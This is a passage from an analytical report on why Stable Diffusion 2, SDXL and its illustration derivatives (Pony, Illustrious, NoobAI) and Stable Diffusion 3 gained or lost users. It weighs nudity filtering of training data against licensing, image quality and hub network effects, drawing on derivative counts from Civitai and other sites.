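| Explicit share of all derivatives (calculated) | 33% | 17% | 41% |
| Hits in three image searches | over 179,000 | 128 | over 300,000 |

The last row adds up the results of searches for "nsfw", "nude" and "naked" among posted images. Civitai displays at most 100,000 results per search. One of the version 1 searches exceeded that limit, and all three SDXL searches apparently did too, since their total is 300,000. The real gaps are therefore probably larger, although an image matching two of the words counts twice.

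The ratios are high compared with other work on the site. Wei and colleagues found that under 9% of Civitai's models had the explicit label at the end of 2023, whereas these figures imply that a third of version 1 models were explicit. The studies cover different periods and may not have identified explicit models in the same way. These differences matter less when comparing generations, provided that the same method was used for all three.

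*Video Deepfake Abuse* treats the pattern as a success for data filtering. Explicit use was high with version 1, almost vanished with version 2, and came back with SDXL. The paper suggests that Stability AI had gone back to training on explicit images for SDXL. It describes a "strong association" and acknowledges that changes in architecture or in the community's preferences may have contributed. It also quotes Reddit users, one of whom wrote that people had abandoned version 2 because it could not generate explicit content. Another called 2.0 "pretty poor for celebrities, artists, and NSFW content", but the title of that post defends the model as "not that bad", and the complaints about celebrities and artists concern the encoder.

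### Splitting the fall in two

Explicit derivatives fell from 37,075 to 186, or about 199-fold. That could happen because people made a smaller proportion of explicit models with version 2, or because they made fewer models of any kind. Let E be the number of explicit derivatives, N the number of non-explicit ones, and r the ratio E/N. Then E = N · r, and the fall from version 1 to version 2 is

E₁/E₂ = (N₁/N₂) · (r₁/r₂)

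199 ≈ 81 × 2.45

Non-explicit derivatives, which a nudity filter should affect least, fell about 81-fold, while the ratio of explicit to non-explicit derivatives fell only 2.45-fold. These two factors multiply to give the fall in explicit derivatives, so a fair comparison uses their logarithms. On that scale, the smaller community accounts for about 83% of the fall.

The result changes little when the comparison uses all derivatives instead of only the non-explicit ones, and the explicit share instead of the ratio. The total falls about 101-fold and the explicit share falls about 1.97-fold, from 33% to 17%, so the smaller community accounts for 87% of the decline.

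Most of the fall in explicit derivatives therefore came from people abandoning the model as a whole. If people had built on version 2 as much as on version 1, and the ratio had stayed at 0.20, Civitai would have had about 15,000 explicit derivatives of version 2. That is well below the 37,075 for version 1 but far above the actual 186 for version 2.

Even the factor of 2.45 is an imperfect measure of how filtering affects people who use a filtered model, because the users who most wanted explicit images were probably the first to leave. Those who stayed would have made fewer explicit models even if version 2 could draw nudes well. The factor of 81 doesn't show that the filter was unimportant, since the filter may be why people left. Someone who wanted a model for both landscapes and nudes would have stayed with version 1 for both, and their landscape models would be missing from version 2's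 count. The filter could have caused nearly all of the 81-fold fall or rather little of it, and the counts alone are not enough to determine how much.

The drop is even steeper in the image searches, at least 1,400-fold. Evidently, people posted few explicit images even with the version 2 models that existed. But without a matching count of non-explicit images, we can't tell how much of this drop reflects fewer version 2 images overall, the way we can with the derivatives.

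### Other reasons to stay away

Lack of time does not explain why version 2 has so few derivatives. It came out three months after version 1 and eight months before SDXL, which has about 30 times as many non-explicit derivatives. Hardware requirements are not a likely cause either. According to Wu and colleagues, the main image network has about 860 million parameters in both 1.5 and 2.1, compared with 2.6 billion in SDXL.

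The change of encoder is much harder to rule out as a cause. It took away the artists and celebrities that many people used the model for, and it came in the same download as the filter. But it may not be the whole explanation, because users began to find new ways of prompting within days, and 2.1 restored many of the old prompts without reviving the model. Users could also have trained missing styles and faces back in with add-ons, as they had with other subjects on version 1, though they could have done the same with nudity. The recovery with SDXL cannot show which of the two changes had hurt version 2, because SDXL used an OpenAI encoder again, alongside a newer OpenCLIP one.

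By late November, users had spent three months making interfaces, tutorials and personalised models for version 1. Switching to version 2 meant retraining those personalised models for a base model that was better at landscapes and worse at people. This surely put some users off, but add-ons made for earlier versions did not work with the later SDXL either, and people rebuilt them, so incompatibility alone did not stop users from adopting a model that offered enough in return.

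Civitai opened in the same month that 2.0 came out, so practically everything on the site dates from a time when people could have chosen version 2. This weakens the idea that version 1 won because the site was already full of its derivatives. The timing may also have magnified a small early preference. People train add-ons for the model that others use, and they use the model that has the most add-ons. If somewhat more of the site's first users favoured version 1, for whatever reason, each new upload gave the next person another reason to choose it. The 81-fold gap could therefore have grown from a much smaller difference in how much people liked the two models.

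The filter probably still had a large part in it. Given how much explicit content people post to Civitai, a model that drew bodies badly was a poor fit for the site, whatever its other merits. The filter also drove away some users who had no interest in nudity, because its cut-off of 0.1 removed so many ordinary pictures of people.

The case for filtering as the explanation is weakest for SDXL. Stability AI did not say whether it had filtered SDXL's training data for explicit images. *Video Deepfake Abuse* infers that it had stopped doing so, largely because explicit use rose again, so that rise is not independent evidence of filtering's effect. Wu and colleagues suspected instead that SDXL had a similar filter to 2.1, because the SDXL base model produced even fewer unsafe images in their test (11.3% against 14.4%). Yet SDXL has the highest ratio of explicit derivatives of the three generations.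 Evidently, a base model that tends not to produce nudity can still become a favourite for explicit work if people like it enough to retrain it.

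## SDXL (2023) and its unrestricted derivatives

Stability AI released SDXL on 26 July 2023, and many people who had skipped Stable Diffusion 2 adopted it. Others retrained it on millions of tagged illustrations, many of them explicit, and produced Pony Diffusion, Illustrious and NoobAI. In a 2026 survey of models advertised for uses that hubs prohibit or restrict, models built on these three outnumbered those built directly on SDXL by nearly ten to one. The lack of a filter probably accounts for part of that lead. The three also draw characters better than SDXL, and no count fully separates the two causes.

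### A clear gain in quality

SDXL produced images of about one megapixel, according to PetaPixel's *Stability AI Releases Powerful New Image Generator Stable Diffusion XL* (2023), and it fixed some faults of earlier versions. Those versions often cut off heads because the training software cropped pictures at random and the network learned to draw cropped pictures. In *SDXL* (2023), Podell, English and colleagues explain that they gave the network each crop's position as an extra input. Setting that input to zero during generation steers the network toward a picture with nothing cut off.

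The company also asked people to choose their favourite among pictures from four models. They chose SDXL by itself 36.9% of the time and SDXL with a second network that refines details 48.4% of the time. Version 1.5 got 7.9% of the choices and version 2.1 got 6.7%. The company was testing its own products, but the result helps explain how users responded to version 2. Moving from 1.5 to 2.1 meant giving up existing add-ons for pictures that people liked no better, although the filter itself may have lowered 2.1's share. Moving to SDXL also meant giving up add-ons, and it required more memory, but people liked its pictures much more.

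Stability AI encouraged people to customise SDXL. It launched the model with a trial feature that could teach it a particular person or product from as few as five images, according to The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion XL 1.0 text-to-image model launches with built-in fine-tuning feature*.

### What Stability AI disclosed about explicit images

Podell and colleagues criticise competitors for secrecy, which they say makes it hard to assess a model's biases. Yet they describe their own training data only as "an internal dataset", with a chart of the image dimensions. Their discussion of limitations covers hands, lettering and social bias but not nudity. They do not mention a filter for explicit content, whereas the model cards for Stable Diffusion 2 named the classifier and its cut-off.

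Stability AI's general statements suggest that it filtered SDXL's training data. According to its *Stable Safety*, the company applies "robust filters on training data to remove unsafe images" in versions of Stable Diffusion that it developed exclusively. It also told Fortune (2023) that it hosted only filtered versions. SDXL seems to be one of the exclusively developed versions, since all eight of the paper's authors worked at Stability AI. But neither statement names SDXL, defines "unsafe" or gives a cut-off. A filter set at 0.98, as in version 2.1, would fit that wording as well as one set at 0.1. Axios' *Child abuse images found in AI training data* (2023) cites a spokesperson who said the company had filtered its LAION data before training, but it is unclear whether SDXL used any of that data.

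The company's statements conflict with the inference in *Video Deepfake Abuse* that the company resumed training on explicit images after the backlash against version 2. A middle possibility is that the company kept a loose filter, which would also fit the low rate of unsafe images that Wu and colleagues found.

SDXL did not immediately appeal to people who wanted explicit pictures. In December 2023, five months after its release, Stanford researchers still considered an older version of Stable Diffusion the most popular model for explicit imagery, according to Fortune. SDXL's derivatives appealed more to these users.

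### Pony Diffusion

The first of the three, Pony Diffusion V6, came from PurpleSmartAI, whose founder goes by AstraliteHeart. It is a version of SDXL trained further on about 2.6 million pictures of anime, cartoon, furry (animals with human traits) and My Little Pony characters. In *Towards Pony Diffusion V7*, AstraliteHeart describes choosing them from a pool of about 10 million, ranked by the founder's own taste. About half of the chosen pictures received detailed captions.

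According to PurpleSmartAI's *Pony Diffusion V6*, the training set contained roughly equal numbers of safe, questionable and explicit pictures. AstraliteHeart puts the safe share above 50%, probably by counting some "questionable" pictures as safe. Either way, the explicit share was far above the 3% or so that LAION's classifier had flagged in LAION-5B.

Each training picture carried tags for its source, quality and rating. Users can put the same tags in a prompt, using "rating_safe" to request images like those rated safe and "rating_explicit" for images like those rated explicit. This gives users control over nudity without removing it from the model.

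Pony still had limits. PurpleSmartAI removed artists' names from the captions and let people opt out of having their work included. The model's licence bans websites that charge money from running it or anything derived from it, unless the company agrees.

PurpleSmartAI also filtered out explicit content involving underage characters. The filter removes direct examples, but a model that can draw both young cartoon characters and explicit scenes still has the combination that Mostaque had warned against.

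### Illustrious and NoobAI

OnomaAI Research uploaded the weights of Illustrious on 20 September 2024, according to the file history of its *Illustrious-xl-early-release-v0* (2024). The training pictures came from Danbooru, a public collection of more than 8 million anime images that volunteers have tagged in detail. *Illustrious* (Park, Koh and colleagues, 2024) reports that the first version was trained on 7.5 million images, each used 20 times. Version 2.0 used 20 million images. The developers removed as few pictures as they could and kept comics and crude drawings that others usually discard, because they wanted the model to cover as many subjects as possible.

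Park and colleagues handled explicit content by labelling it carefully. Developers commonly delete some tags at random during training so that a model does not depend too heavily on any of them. If the deleted tag is the one that marks a picture as explicit, the model trains on nudity paired with an innocent description, and may later produce nudity for an innocent prompt. Park and colleagues noticed this happening, so they never deleted the tags for provocative content. This was meant to make the model connect such content with those tags rather than the rest of the description. Users can then leave the tags out, put them in a negative prompt, or add the rating "general" to ask for something mild.

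Careful tagging, like version 2's filter, is meant to prevent unwanted nudity, but it keeps every picture in the training data and doesn't stop users who type the explicit tag. OnomaAI also released "guided" variants with an added restraint on provocative images. OnomaAI's licence restricts commercial use and closed-source derivatives.

Laxhar Lab, a group whose members list personal accounts on hubs, made NoobAI by training Illustrious further on all of Danbooru up to October 2024 and on pictures from e621, a site for furry art. According to Laxhar Lab's *NoobAI-XL (NAI-XL)*, an early version went through its training data five times on eight H100s, which are graphics processors for data centres. Companies that train base models use far more processors.

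Laxhar Lab prohibits using *NoobAI XL 0.75* for "unethical or offensive content" and bans all commercial use, including of the images it generates. The recommended prompt includes the word "safe", and the recommended negative prompt begins with "nsfw". The model's page still carries Hugging Face's label for material unsuitable for some audiences. The recommended prompts help users who want ordinary pictures, but anyone else can change them.

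OnomaAI Research's *Illustrious XL* lists its starting point as Kohaku XL Beta, which was itself derived from SDXL. The ChenkinNoob team's *ChenkinNoob XL V0.5* extends the same line of models. It builds on NoobAI and includes data up to January 2026, so people were still improving a 2023 design long after newer ones had appeared.

### How a derivative becomes a base model

All these models have SDXL's architecture, but hubs such as Civitai and TensorArt list Pony, Illustrious and NoobAI as separate base models. *Monet* attributes this to community convention. The convention has a practical basis, because an add-on made for one of them may work badly with another.

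Suppose that W_S is one layer of SDXL. Long training on new pictures changes it by D, so the same layer in Pony is

W_P = W_S + D

A LoRA trained on Pony learns a correction, BA, that gives good results when added to Pony's weights, W_P. Loading it into plain SDXL gives W_S + BA, which lacks D, the difference between Pony's weights and SDXL's. For example, suppose a weight is 1.0 in SDXL and 3.0 in Pony. If good results require 3.5, the LoRA learns to add 0.5, which gives only 1.5 on SDXL. The file loads without an error because the weight tables are the same size, but the picture may come out wrong. Most derivatives change SDXL's weights only a little, so a LoRA can work across them, but Pony's training on millions of pictures made D much larger.

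The makers of Illustrious and NoobAI also retrained the text encoders, so the image network receives different numbers for the same word. Prompts also transfer badly. Pony gives its best results with a long string of quality tags that starts with "score_9", which its developer blames on a training error. Illustrious uses different tags, with "masterpiece" for the highest quality.

Anyone with dozens of LoRAs for Pony therefore has the same reason to stay with it that Stable Diffusion 1 users had when version 2 came out. OnomaAI made it easier to switch between its own versions. Park and colleagues show a LoRA for their first version working on version 2.0. They also say they released models without final tuning for looks so that others could build on them more easily.

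This loyalty has limits, since Illustrious arrived after Pony and has about two-thirds more derivatives in the 2026 survey. Many makers evidently put in the work to switch when they liked the new model enough.

### What the eight-hub survey counted

*Monet*, by Wang, Xu and Lin, covers models from October 2022 to May 2026. Two experts read the policies of seven hubs and sorted the uses that at least one hub prohibits or restricts into ten categories, including sexual content, violence, deepfakes and copyright infringement. The eighth site in the study, an archive, publishes no policy. The researchers took 99 keywords from the policies and entered them into each site's search engine.

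The searches returned 42,906 checkpoints and LoRAs. GPT-5, a language model from OpenAI, processed their descriptions and kept 28,948 that clearly generated images from text. It then sorted those by advertised purpose, and 23,947 matched at least one restricted category. Two experts checked a random sample of 500 models at each stage. In the sorting by purpose, 88% of GPT-5's labels were right, and it found 94% of the labels the experts had assigned. GPT-5 sometimes labeled descriptions that warned against a misuse as advertising it.

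Sexual content accounted for 75.74% of the models. The category is broader than pornography. It includes 17,499 models for sexualised poses, camera angles or props and 9,623 for explicit anatomy or fetishes, with many in both groups. About 92% of all the models name their base model.

| Base model | Models in the survey | Share of those naming a base |
|---|---|---|
| Illustrious | 7,917 | 36% |
| Stable Diffusion 1 and 2, combined | 4,812 | 22% |
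| Pony | 4,779 | 22% |
| SDXL | 1,341 | 6% |
| NoobAI | 209 | 1% |
| All others | 3,077 | 14% |

Illustrious, Pony and NoobAI together have 12,905 models, 9.6 times as many as plain SDXL. NoobAI's count is low, perhaps because makers label add-ons that work with NoobAI as Illustrious. Stable Diffusion 1 and 2 share a row, so the collapse of version 2 cannot be confirmed from it, though the Civitai counts suggest that nearly all the models in that row belong to version 1.

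Labels can mislead anyone who studies SDXL, because a search for models labelled "SDXL" in this sample would find only 9% of those built on its architecture. People had come to extend mostly models other than the base model that Stability AI released.

### How much weight the ratio can bear

The survey counts each version of a model, and each copy on another site, separately. That could inflate the lead of Illustrious and Pony if people copy their add-ons more often. The survey identified 9,760 models that hubs had mirrored from elsewhere. Even if all of them belonged to the three illustration families and none to SDXL, removing them would leave those families with 3,145 models, still more than twice SDXL's 1,341. There is no similar limit on the effect of counting multiple versions.

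The choice of keywords is a more serious problem. The researchers searched for restricted content, so their table cannot show what people build in general. The keywords also favour anime models for a reason unrelated to nudity. Intellectual property infringement accounts for 37.85% of the sample, and a LoRA that draws a well-known cartoon character can fall into that category even if all its pictures are innocent. People who make such LoRAs would naturally choose a base model that already draws anime well. The table does not break down base models by category, so the ratio for sexual models alone could be higher or lower than 9.6.

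The sample is also incomplete, and *Monet* describes its total as a lower bound. It contains 10,678 models from Civitai, whereas *Video Deepfake Abuse* counted more than 56,000 there with explicit tags for Stable Diffusion 1 and SDXL alone. Openly advertised models are the easiest to find by keyword, and their mix of base models may differ from that of the rest.

### Ordinary pictures

If the three models owe their success mainly to a lack of restrictions, their lead should shrink or disappear among ordinary pictures. Testing this requires a count of all derivatives by base model. Civitai reported that people trained 446,000 LoRAs on its site in 2024, according to *Video Deepfake Abuse*, but that total combines all base models and content types.

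Wagner and Cetinic's list of the most downloaded add-ons, dominated by version 1.5, is of little use here because it favours old files, includes explicit ones and dates from only four months after Illustrious appeared.

There is better evidence that people valued the models for more than nudity. Stable Diffusion Art's *Pony Diffusion v6 XL*, a guide for users, says that the model draws humans and scenes "equally well, if not better, than any other model". Park and colleagues had people choose between pictures from several anime models, and report that Illustrious beat widely used rivals. This was again a developer's own test, but people in such contests judge pictures on how they look and how well they match the prompt.

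AstraliteHeart calls the detailed captions a breakthrough that contributed greatly to V6's success. Captions help a model follow instructions whether or not the subject is explicit. In the same post, AstraliteHeart concedes that V6's safe pictures lacked variety and that some people used the model in ways that "diverge from my initial vision". So V6 was probably best at characters and less suited to the many other things people ask an image model to draw.

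### Fewer restrictions or better drawing

Pony and Illustrious were trained on far more explicit pictures than plain SDXL, but they also learned thousands of characters and a precise vocabulary of tags. Comparing them with plain SDXL therefore cannot show which difference makes users prefer them. Someone who wants a non-explicit picture of a little-known anime character also has a good reason to choose them.

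Other illustration models based on SDXL are a closer comparison. Park and colleagues list several, including SanaeXL, whose dataset was similar in size to that of Illustrious. SanaeLab's *SanaeXL anime V1.0* describes training the model on about 7.8 million images with a single consumer graphics card. SanaeXL has no row of its own in the survey, so access to millions of tagged illustrations was not enough to make a model a favourite. Longer training, better labels, good timing or luck must also have mattered. If SanaeXL was as unrestricted as Illustrious, the absence of a filter was not enough either.

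The two explanations also overlap. If users are right that a model must be trained on images of naked bodies to draw clothed ones well, then the explicit training images also improved Pony's ordinary output, and someone could prefer Pony for its unfiltered data without wanting explicit images.

The most informative experiment would be to retrain Pony without its explicit images and release only that version. OnomaAI's guided variants are the closest existing comparison, since they differ from the standard models mainly in their added restraint. Comparing downloads of the two would show which people prefer when both are available, but not how many would have left if only the guided variants had been released.

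Still, some users clearly wanted explicit content. The most downloaded model in the survey, with 19 million downloads, is a version of Illustrious for sexual content. Its users could have chosen ordinary Illustrious, which draws characters in much the same way and can already produce explicit pictures. Their choice of a more specialised model suggests that explicit content was a large part of what they wanted, even if they first came to Illustrious for its good drawing.

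## Stable Diffusion 3 Medium (2024): broken anatomy, a disputed licence and a ban

Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 3 Medium on 12 June 2024. It produced legible text in images, which earlier models did badly, but it often drew people with misplaced or merged limbs, and many users blamed the filtering of nudity. Five days later Civitai banned the model because of its licence. Stability AI loosened the licence in July and released a better model, Stable Diffusion 3.5, in October, but few people built on either model. The filtering may well have contributed to the broken anatomy, but the evidence is indirect, and version 3 had enough other problems to lose users anyway.

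### What the research paper described

The company had explained how it filtered its training data in March, in *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2024). Before the main training run, the researchers used nudity detectors to remove explicit images because, they wrote, "data filtering is effective at constraining undesirable capabilities". They also removed near-duplicates, which models tend to memorise, and images that scored low for visual appeal. The paper's description of the nudity filter gives no cut-off, so outsiders cannot tell whether the filter was as strict as the one for Stable Diffusion 2.0.

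The researchers also replaced half of the captions with ones written by CogVLM, a program that describes pictures. They kept the rest because a model trained only on machine-written captions may forget subjects that CogVLM cannot recognise. Finally, they used direct preference optimisation, a method that trains a model on pairs of outputs and pushes it towards the one people preferred.

The model that people compared with rival generators was the paper's largest, with 8 billion parameters. Medium had 2 billion. Stability AI kept a larger version on its own paid services and offered Medium for download. In *Announcing the Open Release of Stable Diffusion 3 Medium*, the company called Medium "suitably sized to become the next standard in text-to-image models" and promised realistic hands and faces.

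### Malformed bodies

Users were soon posting pictures of people with misplaced limbs. Women lying on grass became the best-known example, but other prompts failed too. PetaPixel's *Stable Diffusion 3 AI Makes Eldritch Body Horror Abominations* quotes a Reddit user, quill18, who asked for a "photograph of a person napping in a living room" and got a monster. This user had followed the example set-up supplied with the model and tried very detailed prompts, but got decent pictures only from the example prompts. Another user reported one decent image in 20 attempts.

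People who complain on forums post their worst results, and nobody measured how often the model failed, but the fault was easy to reproduce. *Ridiculed Stable Diffusion 3 release excels at AI-generated body horror* (2024) reports similar results from its own test of a free online demo. The prompt "a man showing his hands" produced a man with two giant hands, both backwards, though each had five fingers.

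None of these prompts asked for nudity. As with version 2, people who wanted ordinary pictures complained as well as those who wanted explicit ones, which made the complaint easier to sympathise with.

### A licence that reached other models

Earlier versions of Stable Diffusion had allowed commercial use without a fee, but version 3 Medium was free only for research and other non-commercial use. Smaller companies could buy a "Creator" licence from $20 a month if they had under $1 million in annual revenue, under $1 million in investment and under 1 million monthly users, according to The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion 3 Medium now available as open source* (2024). Larger companies had to negotiate a licence.

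Civitai was more worried about the free licence's claim over derivative works than about the price. Stability AI (2023) had published a version of this licence, the Non-Commercial Research Community License, the previous December. That version defines "derivative work" to include any model derived from the original model or from its output. If an artist used 30 pictures made with version 3 to train a LoRA for SDXL, the LoRA would contain none of version 3's weights, but it would still be a derivative of version 3 under this definition, and the artist could use it only on Stability AI's terms. If the artist broke those terms, the company could end the licence, and the artist would then have to delete the LoRA. Most makers of add-ons do not disclose their training images, so a hub could not tell which of its files the clause covered.

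On 17 June Civitai's founder, Justin Maier, announced a temporary ban on all Stable Diffusion 3 models and on any model trained on their images. 404 Media's *Stable Diffusion 3's Disastrous Launch Could Change the AI Landscape Forever* quotes his reason, that "this license grants Stability AI too much power". Maier feared that a future owner of the rights could force most of these models offline or charge their creators heavily. The worry was realistic, because Stability AI's chief executive, Emad Mostaque, had stepped down in March, many of its leading researchers had left, and it had just needed rescue money from new investors. A Civitai spokesperson said the pause would last "until the parameters of this latest agreement can be clarified".

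The scope of the ban supports this explanation. It extended to SDXL add-ons trained on version 3's pictures, which Civitai would have had no reason to ban if it had objected to the model's quality or its nudity filter. Maier blamed the broken anatomy on "safety", meaning Stability AI's wish to avoid liability, but did not give that as a reason for the ban.

Civitai was more cautious than the December text required. That text expressly lets people post the model and its derivatives online for download. But it forbids offering them through a hosted service, so Civitai would have needed a separate agreement to use them in its own image generator.

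Others also objected to the licence. Kent Keirsey, who runs the image-generation company Invoke, read it as denying people ownership of the models they had customised. The December text does give them ownership of their derivatives, subject to Stability AI's rights in the original, but that is of little use when they may not sell a model or offer it as a service. On the model's Hugging Face page, juang3d called it useless for serious work in a post titled *LIcense is too limiting*. Someone replied that version 1.5 and SDXL would remain the leading models however good their successors became, because nobody would want to use a model on such terms.

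Later that month Maier, Keirsey and the creator of ComfyUI, a popular program for running these models, launched the Open Model Initiative to promote openly licensed alternatives. Civitai had based its ban on the licence, but the organisers complained in their announcement of both restrictive licences and "compromised capabilities that are unresponsive to community needs".

### The apology and the new terms

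In early July, Stability AI acknowledged in its *License Update* that the model "didn't meet our community's high expectations". The company said its early tests had shown version 3 Medium to be a much better base model than SDXL in most cases. It now called the model a work in progress and promised a much improved one within weeks.

The revised licence, dated 5 July, made commercial use, including hosted services, free for anyone with annual revenue of up to $1 million. The company also ruled out any cap on the number of images. But Stability AI (2024) kept the clause that had alarmed Civitai. It still counts models derived from the original's output as derivative works, and now names LoRAs. The licence remains revocable, and anyone whose licence ends must still delete the model and its derivatives. A new term bans using the model or its images to create or improve a rival base model.

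The main change for hobbyists was a promise the company made outside the contract. It said it would never ask people to delete their images or customised models, even if they never paid, unless they acted illegally or clearly broke its rules. Civitai later lifted the ban, and its generator offered version 3 Medium until July 2025.

The improved model took longer than the weeks Stability AI had promised. The company released Stable Diffusion 3.5 on 22 October, according to SiliconANGLE's launch report (2024). The main version, Large, had 8.1 billion parameters, and a 2.5-billion-parameter Medium followed a week later. Stability AI's *Introducing Stable Diffusion 3.5* says the company chose to develop a better version "instead of a quick fix". It also describes changes that make the model easier to retrain and invites people to sell what they build with it. PetaPixel's *Stable Diffusion 3.5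 Can Generate Pictures of Women Lying Down on Grass* (2024) reported success with the scene that had embarrassed the company in June.

### How a nudity filter could damage anatomy

The users' theory has two parts. The first is that a nudity filter also removes harmless pictures, especially of certain poses. People often wear few clothes when they lie on beaches and beds, so a cautious detector rejects many of these pictures. The second is that clothes hide how limbs join the body, so a model has to be trained on pictures of unclothed people to learn this. A more accurate detector would solve the first problem, but if the second part is right, any effective filter would make the model somewhat worse at drawing bodies.

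A calculation with invented numbers shows how losses of harmless pictures could build up. Suppose a collection has 10,000 pictures of people standing and 500 of people lying down. The filter removes 2% of the standing pictures and 60% of the lying ones, which leaves 9,800 and 200. The model has lost less than 5% of the collection but more than half of its examples of people lying down. The change would barely affect a general test of quality, but anyone who asked for a woman lying on the grass would notice it.

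Stability AI's apology gives this theory some support. Like the users, the company blamed the training data, attributing the main faults to "body poses and words that were too rarely seen in the training set". That is the closest it came to an explanation, but it did not say why those poses were rare. The nudity filter could have removed them, but so could the filter for visual appeal, since a snapshot of a friend asleep on a sofa is seldom beautiful. The poses may also have been uncommon before any filtering. Stability AI did not reply when 404 Media asked about the theory.

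Stability AI had already admitted that the strict filter for version 2.0 drastically reduced the number of people in the training data. Techzine's *Stable Diffusion 3 is a step back for AI images of humans* quotes researchers at AssemblyAI, who also linked that filter to a "relatively reduced ability to depict humans". If Stability AI used a similarly strict filter for version 3, similar damage would be no surprise.

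Maier had taken the theory further in December 2023, claiming that filtering made SDXL worse at bodies too, and that a model that had not learned to draw penises would also draw strange fingers. But SDXL did well in the company's own tests and was a successful base for explicit derivatives, so either its filter was mild or filtering does less harm than Maier thought.

### What controlled tests have found

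Testing the theory properly would require training two models identically, except that only one had the nudity filter, and counting how often each generated a malformed body. No one appears to have run this test, though two experiments come close.

OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* describes an experiment the company ran while preparing DALL·E 2, its 2022 image generator. OpenAI trained two copies of an earlier model, GLIDE, with the same settings, one on all the data and the other on the data left after removing the violent and sexual images its detectors had found. The filtered copy produced less explicit and graphic content, as intended, but it also drew fewer women. When prompted with "a ceo", the unfiltered copy drew mostly men, and the filtered copy drew almost only men.

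The reason was visible in the captions, where filtering had cut the frequency of the word "woman" by 14% but "man" by only 6%. OpenAI suggested that pictures on the web show women in sexualised contexts more often, and that its detectors may also have been biased. The filters had removed about 5% of the dataset, and most of the removed pictures did not break OpenAI's content rules. The company had accepted this deliberately, because it is easier to train a model on something new later than to make it unlearn something.

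This confirms the first half of the users' theory for a different model. A nudity filter can remove many harmless pictures, and it removes them unevenly. But OpenAI measured who appeared in the pictures and did not report whether the filtered copy drew bodies less accurately.

OpenAI also found a partial remedy, which was to give more weight in training to the kinds of picture that the filter had thinned out. It trained a classifier to guess whether a picture came from the filtered or the unfiltered dataset, and then weighted each remaining picture x by

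w(x) = P(unfiltered | x) / P(filtered | x)

In the invented example above, people lying down made up 4.8% of the original collection and 2% of the filtered one, so each remaining picture of them would get a weight of about 2.4. In OpenAI's data, reweighting reduced the changes for "woman" and "man" to about 1%. Reweighting restores the balance but not the variety, because the model in the example still trains on the same 200 pictures and only learns more from each. The filtering steps in the Stable Diffusion 3 paper do not include such a correction.

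OpenAI later loosened its filters. According to its *DALL·E 3 System Card*, this enlarged the training set and reduced the bias against drawing women. OpenAI could do this because DALL·E 3 runs on the company's servers, where ChatGPT can refuse a request. A developer that gives away its weights cannot refuse requests this way, so it has more reason to filter strictly and accept the side effects.

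The other experiment removed pictures of children from the training data instead of nudity. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (2025) compared filtered and unfiltered models trained from the same starting weights and on data in the same order, so that differences between their pictures would come from the filter. The filtered models had difficulty drawing playgrounds. Pictures of playgrounds usually include children, so the filter would have removed many of those too. A nudity filter could similarly make a model worse at drawing reclining bodies, if enough pictures of them are revealing. Only Stability AI has the data needed to determine how large that effect was in version 3.

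### Other explanations for the broken bodies

Medium's small size may have made its problems with anatomy worse, but it cannot explain why the model did worse than older ones that were no bigger. The Stable Diffusion 3 paper found that larger models did better, and Medium has a quarter of the parameters of the version the paper tested against rivals. But the image network in Stable Diffusion 1.5 is less than half as big as Medium, and Techzine points out that earlier models such as SDXL Turbo did not have these problems.

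Later training could have done the damage instead. Stability AI said its safety work continued "throughout testing, evaluation, and deployment", but did not say whether that included retraining the finished model to avoid nudity. Some users got more accurate bodies by putting explicit terms in the negative prompt. If the filter had only kept the model from learning about nudity, those terms should have had little effect. The improvement would fit better with later training that made the model distort pictures close to nudity. However, almost any change to a prompt alters the picture, and a few forum posts are weak evidence for an undisclosed training step. Preference training could also have harmed unusual poses by accident, if the pairs of pictures contained few of them.

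Stability AI called the model a "work in progress", which suggests that it was unfinished. But the company said this only after the backlash, and had launched Medium as its most sophisticated image model. Still, the staff departures make a rushed release plausible. The hands also support the idea of a general fault, since the model drew even clothed men's hands badly, and a nudity filter should have left plenty of pictures of those in the training data.

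Users' prompts may have contributed to the problem. Version 3 combines three text encoders, and the machine-written captions in its training data were more detailed than most people's prompts. The company said in July that everyone was still learning how to use the new design. Unsuitable prompts would explain why the example prompts worked when a user's own did not, but not why quill18's detailed prompts failed too.

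The improvement in Stable Diffusion 3.5 does not show whether the nudity filter caused the earlier failures. Stability AI did not say in its announcement whether it had changed the filter. If the filter was looser, the improvement would support the users who had blamed it, but if it was the same, the filter alone did not prevent a model from drawing a woman on grass. The first 3.5 models were also four times the size of version 3 Medium, and 3.5 Medium had not yet been released when PetaPixel reported the improvement.

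The broken anatomy probably had several causes. The main one was most likely a shortage of training images showing certain poses. Stability AI gave this explanation, and it fits the known side effects of filtering. The nudity filter is a plausible cause of the shortage, but how much it contributed is unknown.

### Few people built on version 3

From 31 July 2025, Stability AI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) prohibited sexually explicit content, even from people who run the weights on their own computers. The licence incorporates this policy and allows the company to update it. The rule did not apply to SDXL or version 1.5. Civitai removed the affected models from its generator, along with all images rated R or above that people had made with them. It also revealed how little people used the new models.

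Civitai's *Update on Stability AI Acceptable Use Policy Change* (2025) counted 563 add-ons, merges and other derivatives that the site's generator would no longer offer, and said they had "historically seen very limited use". The earlier count of SDXL derivatives on Civitai was about 46,600. The 563 include derivatives of several other models, such as SDXL Turbo, so fewer than 563 were for versions 3 and 3.5. Fewer than 6,000 images were to be removed, from a site where people had posted more than 40 million by the end of 2024. Explicit use was therefore already rare before the new policy prohibited it.

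*Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (Africa, Heine and colleagues, 2026), a more recent study from the UK AI Security Institute, examined 63,288 LoRAs, whatever their purpose, on a large hub that it does not name. The table below compares its figures with those from *Monet*, the survey of models advertised for restricted uses.

| Base model | Share of LoRAs for all purposes, one hub | Restricted-use models, eight sites |
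|---|---|---|
| FLUX, all versions | 68.7% | 1,960 |
| SDXL and the families derived from it | 18.5% | 14,246 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 and 3.5 | under 2.0% | 11 (version 3.5 only) |

Africa and colleagues count Stable Diffusion 2 and 3 together, so version 3's own share must be below 2.0%. It was unpopular for ordinary add-ons as well as explicit ones.

The licence dispute explains only part of version 3's failure. It kept the model off the main hub in its first weeks, when people decide whether a model is worth learning, and it drove companies such as Invoke to seek alternatives. But Stable Diffusion 3.5 launched with the looser licence and drew bodies better, and people still did not return. By then FLUX.1, a strong alternative, had been out for almost three months. Version 2.1 had similarly failed to win users back after correcting the faults of 2.0, though it came within two weeks and 3.5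 took four months.

### Why eleven models prove little

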